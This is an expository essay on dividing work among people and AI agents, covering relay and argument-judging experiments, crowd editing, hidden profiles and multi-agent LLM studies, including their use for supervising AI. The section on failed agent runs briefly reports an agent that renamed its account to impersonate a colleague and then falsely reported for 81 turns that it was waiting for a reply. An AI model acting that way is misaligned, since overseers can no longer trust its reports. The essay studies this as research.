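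Checking can discourage people whose work depends on initiative, such as thinking of ways the plant could fail that nobody has listed. Aghion and Tirole contrast this work with monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking makes people behave better. Spot checks on whether a reviewer has read her page are monitoring, so they shouldn't discourage her in the same way.

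The subordinate may also withhold information that would help the principal investigate. If the principal finds the answer, the subordinate gets her choice of project, which might be worth half as much to him as his own favourite. If she doesn't, he gets his favourite whenever he has found it, say 80 per cent of the time, so he is better off if she stays ignorant. In the basic model, he would lose this motive if she gave him formal authority, because she could no longer use what she learned to overrule him. Keeping the final say over people with different aims may therefore make the summaries a principal receives less informative.

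Even so, people are reluctant to give up decisions. Dessein and Holden cite experiments by Bartling and colleagues in which participants valued being in control at an average of 17 per cent of the money at stake. In Dessein and Holden's own model, managers who enjoy deciding sometimes keep decisions they know nothing about, and the problem tends to be worst at the top. In their example, a university needs to hire an economist. The head of economics always knows who the best candidate is, but favours his own department. A dean who knows nothing about the candidates can leave the choice to him and be sure of an informed decision. The president has less reason to delegate, because the dean may know no more than the president and pass the decision down to the head of economics, whose aims are furthest from the president's. So the president is more likely to choose for himself, without knowing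 the candidates. Escalation can fail in the same way if a hard claim reaches a senior reviewer who can't judge it but would rather settle it herself than send it to the metallurgist.

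## Experiments that split work or information among people

An economic model can show what happens if each handoff loses a tenth of the content, but not how much people actually lose. Ought began to study this between September and November 2018 with a relay of computer programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a math puzzle that required a program, then left notes and code for the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

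The volunteers worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so solo players with the same time would probably have solved far more than a tenth of the puzzles. But nobody ran that comparison, and 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code set a digit incorrectly. The bug remained through the last turn because the program had become too complicated for anyone to search in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the final answer was off by a hundred-millionth. One participant later recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

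Short turns are expensive because every player has to read before working. Suppose a puzzle takes one person 45 minutes, of which eight go on understanding it and 37 on solving it, and each new player also needs eight minutes to catch up:

| Length of a turn | Minutes left for solving | Players needed | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 19 | 189 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 6 | 85 minutes |
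| 30 minutes | 22 | 2 | 53 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 37 | 1 | 45 minutes |

If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, a chain with ten-minute turns never finishes. Some players noticed this and began labeling their notes and striking out dead ends. On one puzzle, several players used their turns to tidy the notes and write down what to do next.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

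Ought (2018) designed the relay to see how people would divide work if they didn't have to use a tree of questions. Ought (2020) did impose a tree in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, to test whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones.

An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim with several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second reader added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, a judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations, or how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The claim passed only if every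 step passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument guessed correctly on 20 of 51, no better than chance. These are the best results Ought could get from each kind of argument while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
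| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the gain is modest. The judges who saw arguments with subclaims accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Those figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. In the last row, the best rule came close to rejecting a claim if any judge's estimate on any step was below 23 per cent. An argument received about 32 judgements on average, so one very doubtful judge could be enough to reject it. That fits Sah and Stiglitz's result that lenient reviewers do better when more of them must approve, since Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. More conventional rules did worse. Requiring a median estimate of at least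 75 per cent on each step produced the right verdict only 55 per cent of the time.

The judges were most useful when several of them strongly doubted the same step. Nine of the 25 false claims had a step that about a quarter or more of its judges gave less than a 25 per cent chance of being valid. Only one of the 24 true claims had such a step. Strong doubt from that many judges was therefore good evidence that a claim was false, but the other 16 false claims had no step that drew it.

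Ought then examined nine false acceptances in detail. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The person writing the rebuttal could only quote from the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

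Other false claims were accepted because the quotations lacked context. One was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for about 200. Ought describes cases like this in which a claim seems more than 60 per cent likely from a quotation alone but less than 10 per cent likely from the full review.

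True claims failed for a similar reason. Of the 12 false rejections that Ought examined, six involved evidence too indirect to fit into a small argument. In one review, for example, a long paragraph about a character's miserable week leaves the reader with a favourable impression of the film, though no single sentence praises it. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12.

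Larger trees might work better, but the experiment gives little evidence either way. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent is too small to show that subclaims helped, and some of the judges who saw subclaims also had more text to read. The employees had also chosen claims that suited small arguments. Ought hoped that trees five levels deep would eventually handle whole collections of books. Its list of factored cognition work includes no later trial with people, and the entries from 2022 are tools for splitting tasks among language models.

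The experiment also lacked a comparison with people who read the whole review. Ought defined the right answer as the opinion of someone who had done so, so an ordinary reader of the full text would probably have scored well above 69 per cent. Splitting a one-page text made the task harder, and Ought was testing whether people could still do it.

### Find, fix, verify

Businesses that pay crowds of strangers for small jobs split work for the more ordinary reason that much of what they get back is bad. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a word processor that sends paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They found that roughly 30 per cent of the work on open-ended tasks was poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected only one character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective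 with a string of ten.

Bernstein and colleagues divided editing into three stages. First, up to ten workers mark passages that need attention, and the system keeps any passage that at least a fifth of them marked. Three to five other workers then each rewrite the same passage, and three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Finding is separate from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will choose the easiest mistake and leave the rest, which a worker assigned a particular passage can't do.

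The test of the procedure used five texts that contained 49 errors of spelling, grammar and style. The workers found 33 of the errors and fixed 29. Most of the loss therefore happened in the find stage, which missed 16 errors that no later vote could recover. Microsoft Word's checker found only 15 errors, but these included some that the workers had missed, and together the workers and the checker found 82 per cent. The workers also caught a grammatical mistake in the paper itself that eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

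The vote worked much better for proofreading than for a second task, shortening a text:

| | Raw suggestions that were ungrammatical | Result after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 28 of 62 (45%) | 29 of the 33 errors found were fixed |
| Shortening | 37 of 126 (29%) | 18 of the 92 suggestions left were ungrammatical (20%) |

In proofreading, the voters only had to pick the best correction, so one good suggestion per passage was enough. If each of three independent suggestions has a 30 per cent chance of being poor, all three are poor less than 3 per cent of the time. In shortening, the writer wanted many alternatives, so the voters had to judge every suggestion. They removed about half of the ungrammatical ones, along with 15 good ones.

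Some of the remaining mistakes were composition errors. In one technical sentence, two workers shortened neighbouring passages. One cut the explanation in brackets and the other cut the main phrase. Each cut made sense separately, but the results no longer matched. Both workers could read the whole paragraph but not each other's edit. Workers could also vote to delete a passage but couldn't repair the sentence around it, which left stray punctuation and missing capitals.

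Bernstein and colleagues also measured how well crowd workers followed instructions written by other people. They asked students and office staff to describe a task in their own words, and one of the researchers wrote some descriptions too. Workers understood what the writer wanted in 88 per cent of cases, but only 71 per cent of the results were free of mistakes. Workers often missed the second of two requirements. For example, when a writer asked for a picture and proof that it was free to reuse, some workers found only a picture.

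Proofreading one 49-word paragraph took 77 workers and cost $4.76. Shortening a paragraph took a median of about two minutes of work, but workers took another 18 minutes to notice and accept the tasks. The paper compares the crowd with Microsoft Word rather than with a single competent proofreader, so it shows that the procedure can get decent work out of unreliable workers but not that it beats hiring one reliable person.

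### Small tasks without handoffs

Splitting a task among several people also makes each person's part smaller. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, isolated the effect of size by giving all the parts to the same person. Each of their 110 participants added up a receipt, sorted seven lines of text or transcribed half a minute of speech, doing the task both whole and in pieces. In the split receipt task, for example, participants saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.

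People made fewer mistakes on all three tasks when the work was split into pieces, and 77 per cent preferred working that way. The estimated chance of a wrong receipt total fell from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise. The split tasks took longer overall, mainly because people had to enter more numbers or make more comparisons. Transcription took about the same time either way, perhaps because people given the whole recording already paused it and transcribed it in parts.

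Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the tasks eight times with small arithmetic problems. The interruptions slowed people down when they were adding up a whole receipt, but had little effect on their speed when the task was split into pieces. The evidence that splitting protects people from interruptions in general was weak, and interruptions did not affect the number of mistakes in either version.

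These conditions favour splitting, because the researchers chose tasks with known, clean divisions and nobody had to explain anything to a colleague. The results suggest that a weak reviewer may judge a short, self-contained part more carefully than the same material inside a long report. They don't show how much of that advantage remains when one person has to hand work to another.

Someone also has to work out how to divide a job. In 2012, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann tested Turkomatic, a system in which crowd workers do this themselves and then complete the parts. The workers were only partly successful on their own, but the work improved substantially when the person who had commissioned it watched the plan develop and corrected it. This is discouraging for questions that are too hard for everyone available, because whoever corrects the plan has to know what a good one looks like.

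### When each person holds some of the facts

Suppose three reviewers must choose between two sites for a chemical plant. The northern site has six advantages and the southern site has four, all equally important. Every reviewer knows all four southern advantages, but each knows a different two of the northern ones. Each therefore counts four advantages for the south and two for the north, so all three vote for the south, although the north is better by six to four. Every reviewer correctly judged the facts she had, and a larger panel with the same division of facts would vote the same way.

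Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The obvious solution is to let the reviewers talk, but facts that everybody knows are more likely to come up. If each reviewer mentions each fact she knows with probability m, a fact known to all three comes up with probability

```
1 − (1 − m)³
```

while a fact known to only one comes up with probability m. If m is 30 per cent, these are 66 and 30 per cent. After the discussion, a typical reviewer knows her own two northern advantages and 30 per cent of the other four, or 3.2 in all, so she still prefers the south. To change her mind, her colleagues would have to mention more than half of what only they know.

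In the classic experiment, by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the same information was divided so that most members began by preferring someone else, an arrangement called a hidden profile, only 18 per cent did. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. Groups that brought up more of their members' private facts did better. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

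Mentioning every fact doesn't fully solve the problem, because people give more weight to facts that support what they already prefer. Psychologists have estimated from experiments that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail, even if they shared everything they knew and coordinated perfectly. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore argues that a group has to work through information intensively and with little bias, both when it discusses the facts and when its members evaluate them.

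Organised disagreement can improve a group's decisions. *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared free discussion with discussions in which some members had to argue against the group's favoured option. The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions, but their members got on worse, which might make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

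A planned review should be less vulnerable than these groups in one respect, because the reviewer of page 31 knows that nobody else has read it, whereas a member of a discussion group may not realise that only she has a particular fact. The reviewer can also write the fact down before she forms a view about the whole plant. As with the two valves, she should report the fact as well as her verdict, so that a coordinator can count six advantages against four.

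### Messages passed along a chain

Bartlett's participants passed on stories and drawings. To study how a judgement of danger changes as people pass it on, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) sent information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains produced different messages.

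People's opinions of the risk survived better than the facts because each person adjusted the message to fit their existing beliefs, and so influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, slight biases grew into strong ones, even when the original message contradicted them. A chief reviewer at the end of such a chain might receive a confident warning or reassurance with little of the evidence for it, and she could infer almost nothing from the agreement of everyone along the chain.

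Chains do better when each person can test what the last one passed on. Goldhaber and Evans point to research in which successive people improved a tool although they could pass on only limited information about it. Trying to pass on a theory of why the tool worked could even make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging experiment. A player in the programming relay could likewise run the code and check the final answer. Few parts of a safety report can be tested that quickly, so errors in the notes would be harder to detect.

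### Do these trials count against splitting hard problems?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's failure was predictable and that splitting problems is a poor basis for supervising AI. He called his argument deliberately one-sided. He wrote that large organisations usually divide intellectual work badly, even though most people in them are trying to help and firms would profit greatly from doing it well. He expected a business owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than an owner who knows no law working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business.

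He had also heard from a relay player that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. Goldhaber and Evans don't report that pattern, but they do describe messy notes that players struggled to navigate.

Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. He objects that supervising AI would require people to divide nearly every problem they meet, including subproblems, and that one part nobody can divide may spoil the result. This objection is stronger than the relay result because more examples of successful division don't refute it. Escalation resolves it only as long as someone can handle the indivisible part alone.

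Researchers who are more hopeful replied that the relay couldn't distinguish their view from his, because both sides expected the same result. Before anyone played, one of them had predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for a hard puzzle, that a relay might take more than 50 times as long as one person, and that easier puzzles would go better. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

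They also said that relay players had no chance to learn a division of labour. Most of the 103 volunteers worked on only a few puzzles, while copies of an AI model could all use a method that its developers had refined once. Wentworth accepted that the difference was real, but thought that supporters should then make it central to their proposals and test it with people. He was less impressed by the argument that AI systems could use much larger trees. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so supporters need a separate reason to expect that trend to reverse.

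The two sides also disagreed about motives. Much of the economics of organisations attributes inefficiency to people wanting different things, and copies of one AI model might not have that problem. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He added that in a large tree, the most persuasive messages are the most likely to reach the top, whether or not they are true. In the chains of Moussaïd and colleagues, people reshaped messages without any apparent conflict of interest, which supports a weaker version of this worry.

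In a 2021 experiment, Almaatouq, Alsobay, Yin and Watts asked 1,200 people to assign students to rooms under various constraints, and made the task harder by adding students, rooms and constraints. On complex versions, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest of the people working separately and more efficient than the most efficient of them. Everyone in a group could see the whole problem and discuss it, so the result supports teamwork on complex problems but is not evidence that the same people would do as well with one constraint each.

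The small trials are therefore weak evidence about the limits of splitting, but they revealed failures that more people and longer trees wouldn't automatically fix. Longer turns would have let the relay players spend less of their time catching up, but wouldn't have helped Ought's judges notice that an argument lacked evidence, or helped two editors make matching cuts when neither could see the other's. Fixing those failures would require a different way of dividing the work or messages that carry more information. People might find such a fix with practice, and Ought proposed letting critics explain what was missing instead of only quoting.

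The hidden-profile results are harder to dismiss as the product of a few small trials, but most of those groups also consisted of strangers who met once. A better test would give teams months to practise dividing the work on material that takes days to read, then compare them with individuals who had the same total working time and could read all of it.

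## Experiments in which AI models handle parts of a task

Nobody measured how well the relay players would have done alone. That comparison is easier with AI models, because a researcher can give the same model a task both whole and in parts, and repeat the test hundreds of times. Researchers first wanted to know whether splitting could work at all. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that people could check each step without reading the whole book. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models break a question into subquestions and answer each separately, mainly so that the written reasoning would show more faithfully how the model reached its answer. More recent experiments compare divided and undivided work directly.

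### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one AI agent with four kinds of team. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search and reacting to the results. Members of an independent team work without contact, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator who assigns the work and checks what comes back. Members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

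The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. All of them used the same tools and instructions, and a team had to share the reasoning budget that a single agent had to itself. These are the average success rates:

| Task set | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
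|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes ranging from a gain of 80.8 per cent for centralised teams on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0 per cent for independent teams on planning. In percentage points, these are a gain of 28 and a loss of 40. The average over all teams and task sets is a loss of 0.3 per cent, which is of little use for predicting the result on any particular task.

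The financial questions divide naturally. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third can examine the effect on operations. A single agent working through these in turn tended to search too narrowly. In the Minecraft tasks, each move changes what is possible next. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

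Even in finance, dividing the task may explain only part of the gain. Independent teams, whose members never exchanged messages, improved from 35 to 55 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having several agents search at once, with coordination adding another eight points.

The budgets may also have been less equal than the design suggests. Hybrid teams took 44 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent, and had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, the units in which developers measure text. If the teams used more computing power in total, their average result looks worse.

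### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop outperforming a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. This is plausible, since a better agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination takes as much effort as before. Software repairs and planning fit the pattern. On office tasks, however, one agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better, at 66 per cent.

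The evidence for the exact threshold is limited. It comes from a statistical model in which one term describes how the benefit of extra agents changes as a single agent's success rate rises. That term is only suggestive when the researchers correct for testing 19 terms together, and it loses significance when they account for all the data coming from six task sets. The term that remains significant after both corrections shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well. The threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with software repairs or command-line tasks, but each result is based on only 20 tasks, so a single success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points.

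The statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in success on combinations left out when fitting it (R-squared 0.373). A simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so measuring how teams coordinate adds little to the prediction of success rates. The full model is better at choosing between arrangements, and picks the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations left out, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But it predicts success rates poorly on a task set not used to fit it, and someone planning a new kind of review would need that prediction.

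### What a seventeenfold error means

Kim and colleagues also report from the same experiments that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced while working. They do not measure the increase in wrong final answers, which could not be 17-fold on tasks where one agent already fails about half the time.

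Going by the paper's average success rates, single agents failed 53 per cent of the time, centralised teams 54 per cent, and independent teams 63 per cent, or 1.2 times as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues put the amplification of final errors at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figures also did not help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination. They suggest that a coordinator that checks the work keeps mistakes from spreading better than no check at all, but they do not show how much this improves the answers.

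Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions, compared with 8 per cent for centralised teams. Splitting a task can therefore reduce lost context as well as cause it, perhaps because a coordinator that reads short reports overlooks less than an agent working through one long record. More contact between agents did not always help, as misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures affected 12 per cent of cases in hybrid teams and 2 per cent in centralised ones.

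Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team. On web research, for all three companies' models, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than those with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But the coordinators combined search results from cooperative workers, which is easier than judging workers who might mislead them.

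### Evidence that nobody used

A team can fail even when it has the information it needs to correct itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents worked together back to the first mistake that led to each failure. That mistake typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. It began with an agent's own plans, evidence or memory in 71 of the runs, and with the messages and handoffs between agents in only 11. Most of these failures were therefore closer to component errors that the rest of the team didn't correct than to composition errors.

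In 72 per cent of the failed runs, something the agents saw or wrote contradicted the mistake before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those runs, or about 63 per cent of all failed runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but the response never removed the error.

Wang and colleagues describe an example from another experiment, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The record showed twice that something was wrong.

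It can also be hard to tell which part of a team failed. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had given. People who had earlier labelled these runs mostly blamed one of the other agents. Anyone relying on those labels would have tried to improve an agent when the fault was in the software.

An AI model made the annotations behind these percentages, except for the count of filtered runs, and it was highly confident about only 38 of the 95 runs. The sample also includes only failures, so it can't show how often teams notice contrary evidence and recover. Still, a chief reviewer shouldn't assume that a warning in the file will reach her, or that anyone will act on it if it does.

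### A million steps with a plan supplied

Meyerson and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in their million-step run by choosing a task in which each agent needs very little information. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. When leading reasoning models of the time had to solve the whole puzzle at once, they failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, where most of the researchers work.

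In the divided version, each agent made a single move. It received the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The agent replied with its move and the new position, which went to the next agent.

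The researchers had therefore supplied both the division into steps and the instructions for each step. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test how long AI models can follow instructions without a mistake, not whether the models could work out the instructions themselves.

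Without voting, the model, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake about once in a thousand steps, roughly the length of the ten-disk puzzle. At that error rate, the formula for voting until one answer is ahead gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run if the required lead is two votes, and 99.9 per cent if it is three. The researchers chose three, and the run contained no mistakes.

With at least three votes on every step, the run took more than 3.1 million calls to the model. Nearly all the cost came from those first three votes, because few steps needed more. To keep the cost down, the researchers estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps, then compared what a complete run would cost with each model. A small, cheap model would cost thousands of dollars less than more capable ones from the same company. When the steps are this simple, correcting a weak model's occasional mistakes costs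 less than using a stronger model that makes fewer.

This calculation assumes that errors in different votes are independent. To test this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But at this error rate, each run would contain only about ten mistakes, so the test could have detected only a strong overlap between the two runs' mistakes.

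In the full run, some mistakes were correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but the number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and kept contradicting itself. The researchers therefore discarded long or malformed answers and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which two votes were both wrong.

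One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Some copies of the model misread which end of a list was the top of a stack, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These copies recorded the resulting stacks in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers. The right answer eventually won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most common. If most copies had misread the list in the same way, the vote would have chosen the wrong move and spoiled the run, however reliable the other million steps were.

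Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the system had to find its own way to divide the task. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and a rule for joining the results. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the system then split the parts again. With enough votes, it solved all the problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This is closer to reviewing an unfamiliar report, although people already know several good ways to divide up a multiplication.

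### When correct parts make a wrong whole

Voting on each step would not have corrected the sum of 1160 and 2245, because the error came from joining two correct answers, 33 and 105, to give 33105 instead of 3405. If the last two digits of each number are random, a carry into the hundreds is needed 49.5 per cent of the time, so even perfect reviewers would produce a wrong total in about half of all cases.

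Shin and colleagues studied this problem in very small AI models, with 14.2 million parameters, so they could control what the models had learned. A model first learned to add three- to seven-digit numbers. It then produced its own training examples by joining shorter sums, and gradually worked up to 23-digit numbers. Training on these joined sums worked better than training on the model's direct answers to the long sums, which gave little or no improvement. But the improvement lasted only when a filter removed every sum with a carry across the join.

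The model even learned to solve sums with carries across the join, although the filter had removed all such examples. It had probably learned to carry within the blocks, where carries still occurred, and could apply this across the join.

Filtering was much less successful on a second task, in which the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Suppose one reviewer reads 01111 and another reads 11200. The first correctly reports a run of four 1s and the second a run of two. The joining rule picks the longer run, four, but the two runs are next to each other in the full sequence and form a run of six.

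Removing such examples also removed every example of a run longer than the runs in its parts, and the model never learned to recognise these. When the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half, the model's accuracy was close to zero, with or without filtering. Its overall accuracy was high, so that figure alone would not have revealed the failure.

The two tasks need different fixes. In the addition problem, the answer 105 already contains the missing information, so a better joining rule is enough. In the other task, "four 1s" and "two 1s" don't show whether the runs touch, so no joining rule could reliably give the right answer unless each reviewer also reported the run at the edge of her section. The two valves that share a vent pipe pose the same difficulty.

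Filtering safety reports in the same way would remove every report in which two pages interact. Reviewers trained on the remaining reports might learn about interactions from examples within a single page, as the model learned about carries. But if some dangers only arise between pages, the reviewers would never see an example of one. They would still score highly when tested on the filtered reports, and the score would not reveal this gap.

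Shin and colleagues' route-finding task isolates errors made within single rooms, because routes through separate rooms always join correctly. If accuracy on a row of rooms were the single-room accuracy multiplied once for each room, a model that began with 79.9 per cent accuracy on one room would have averaged 25 per cent on rows of two to thirteen rooms, and one that began with 99.4 per cent would have averaged 96 per cent. The models actually averaged 19.4 and 80.9 per cent, because they had trained on their own mistakes and had to find the whole route in one attempt.

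Splitting a task imperfectly can still be better than not splitting it. In a more realistic test, a model wrote short programs that process text in several steps, such as taking the first five lines of a file and then sorting them. It was right more often when it wrote a command for each step and joined the commands than when it wrote the whole program at once. Training on the joined programs also helped it write longer programs than it had seen. The improvement was smaller for commands that had never appeared in the joined examples, the same gap in coverage as with the long runs.

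### How large each part should be

The Hanoi puzzle is well suited to being split into the smallest possible parts, because three short lists contain everything an agent needs and votes on longer sequences of moves rarely match. Most work cannot be summarised so briefly, so smaller parts eventually leave reviewers without context they need.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested different ways to divide decisions about cross-border value-added tax among AI workers. Each case required five decisions: what kind of product it was, which country's rules applied, what the rate was, whether an exemption applied, and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos changed only how many decisions each worker handled, keeping the model, tools and instructions for combining results the same, and ran each arrangement five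 times on 40 invented cases.

| Arrangement | Cases right |
|---|---|
| One worker makes all five decisions | 72% |
| Either of two intermediate divisions | 83% |
| Five workers make one decision each | 77% |

The single worker's first mistake was most often about which country's rules applied. With five workers, the first mistake was usually in the last decision, which depends on the other four. This fits the idea that large parts overload a worker and small parts make the results harder to combine.

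The evidence is only suggestive, though. The advantage of the intermediate divisions over five separate workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent with the same total text budget was 6.5 points less accurate than the intermediate division chosen for comparison, but the margin of error included zero, so much of the gain may have come from the larger budget. That explanation also fits the 16-point rise in accuracy when Santos made the single worker time out and start again, which was larger than the gain from any division.

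Dividing the task also made the system more vulnerable to false records. When Santos replaced one record with a false one in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement. It fell most in those with the most workers, which had outperformed the single worker but now did worse. A format check can't catch such a record, and a worker with a narrow task may have nothing to compare it with. By contrast, every arrangement coped with timeouts and the loss of a shared tool, probably because missing information is easier to notice than false information.

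Splitting a task into more parts can also mean more discussion. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve implies about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with seven for one agent. With a fixed budget, these extra turns leave each agent little for its own part of the work. Teams of one weaker Google model performed best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of a stronger Google model performed best with fewer.

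*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for mistakes in mathematical proofs by checking parts of several sizes. The system splits a proof into two consecutive parts, then keeps splitting each part in two until it is a single step or the splitting reaches a maximum depth. An AI model searches for errors in the whole proof and in every part produced along the way. The model always receives the complete proof along with the part it should concentrate on, so it can use information from elsewhere in the proof when it checks that part.

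A second stage then checks each suspected error. The system rejects a proof if even one serious error is confirmed, and models that search many parts will report some errors that aren't there. Without the check, the system would reject many good proofs, as Ought's judges rejected many true claims. Nie and colleagues found that judging a particular suspected error was much easier for a model than judging a whole proof. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.90 on suspected errors and 0.68 on whole proofs.

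They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate reviewers who could not reliably solve the problems themselves. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that one of these models rejected while losing no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones:

| | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole proof | 38% | 36% |
| Search at several sizes, then check | 70% | 58% |
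| The same, with a specially trained checker | 90% | 62% |

Adding more votes on the whole proof eventually stopped helping. Averaged over the benchmarks and models, the two-stage system left human experts with 46 per cent fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and 57 per cent fewer with a trained checker. These figures combine the benefits of searching at several sizes and checking each suspected error separately. They also depend on a rejection cut-off chosen with the right answers known, which might reject more valid proofs on a new kind of problem.

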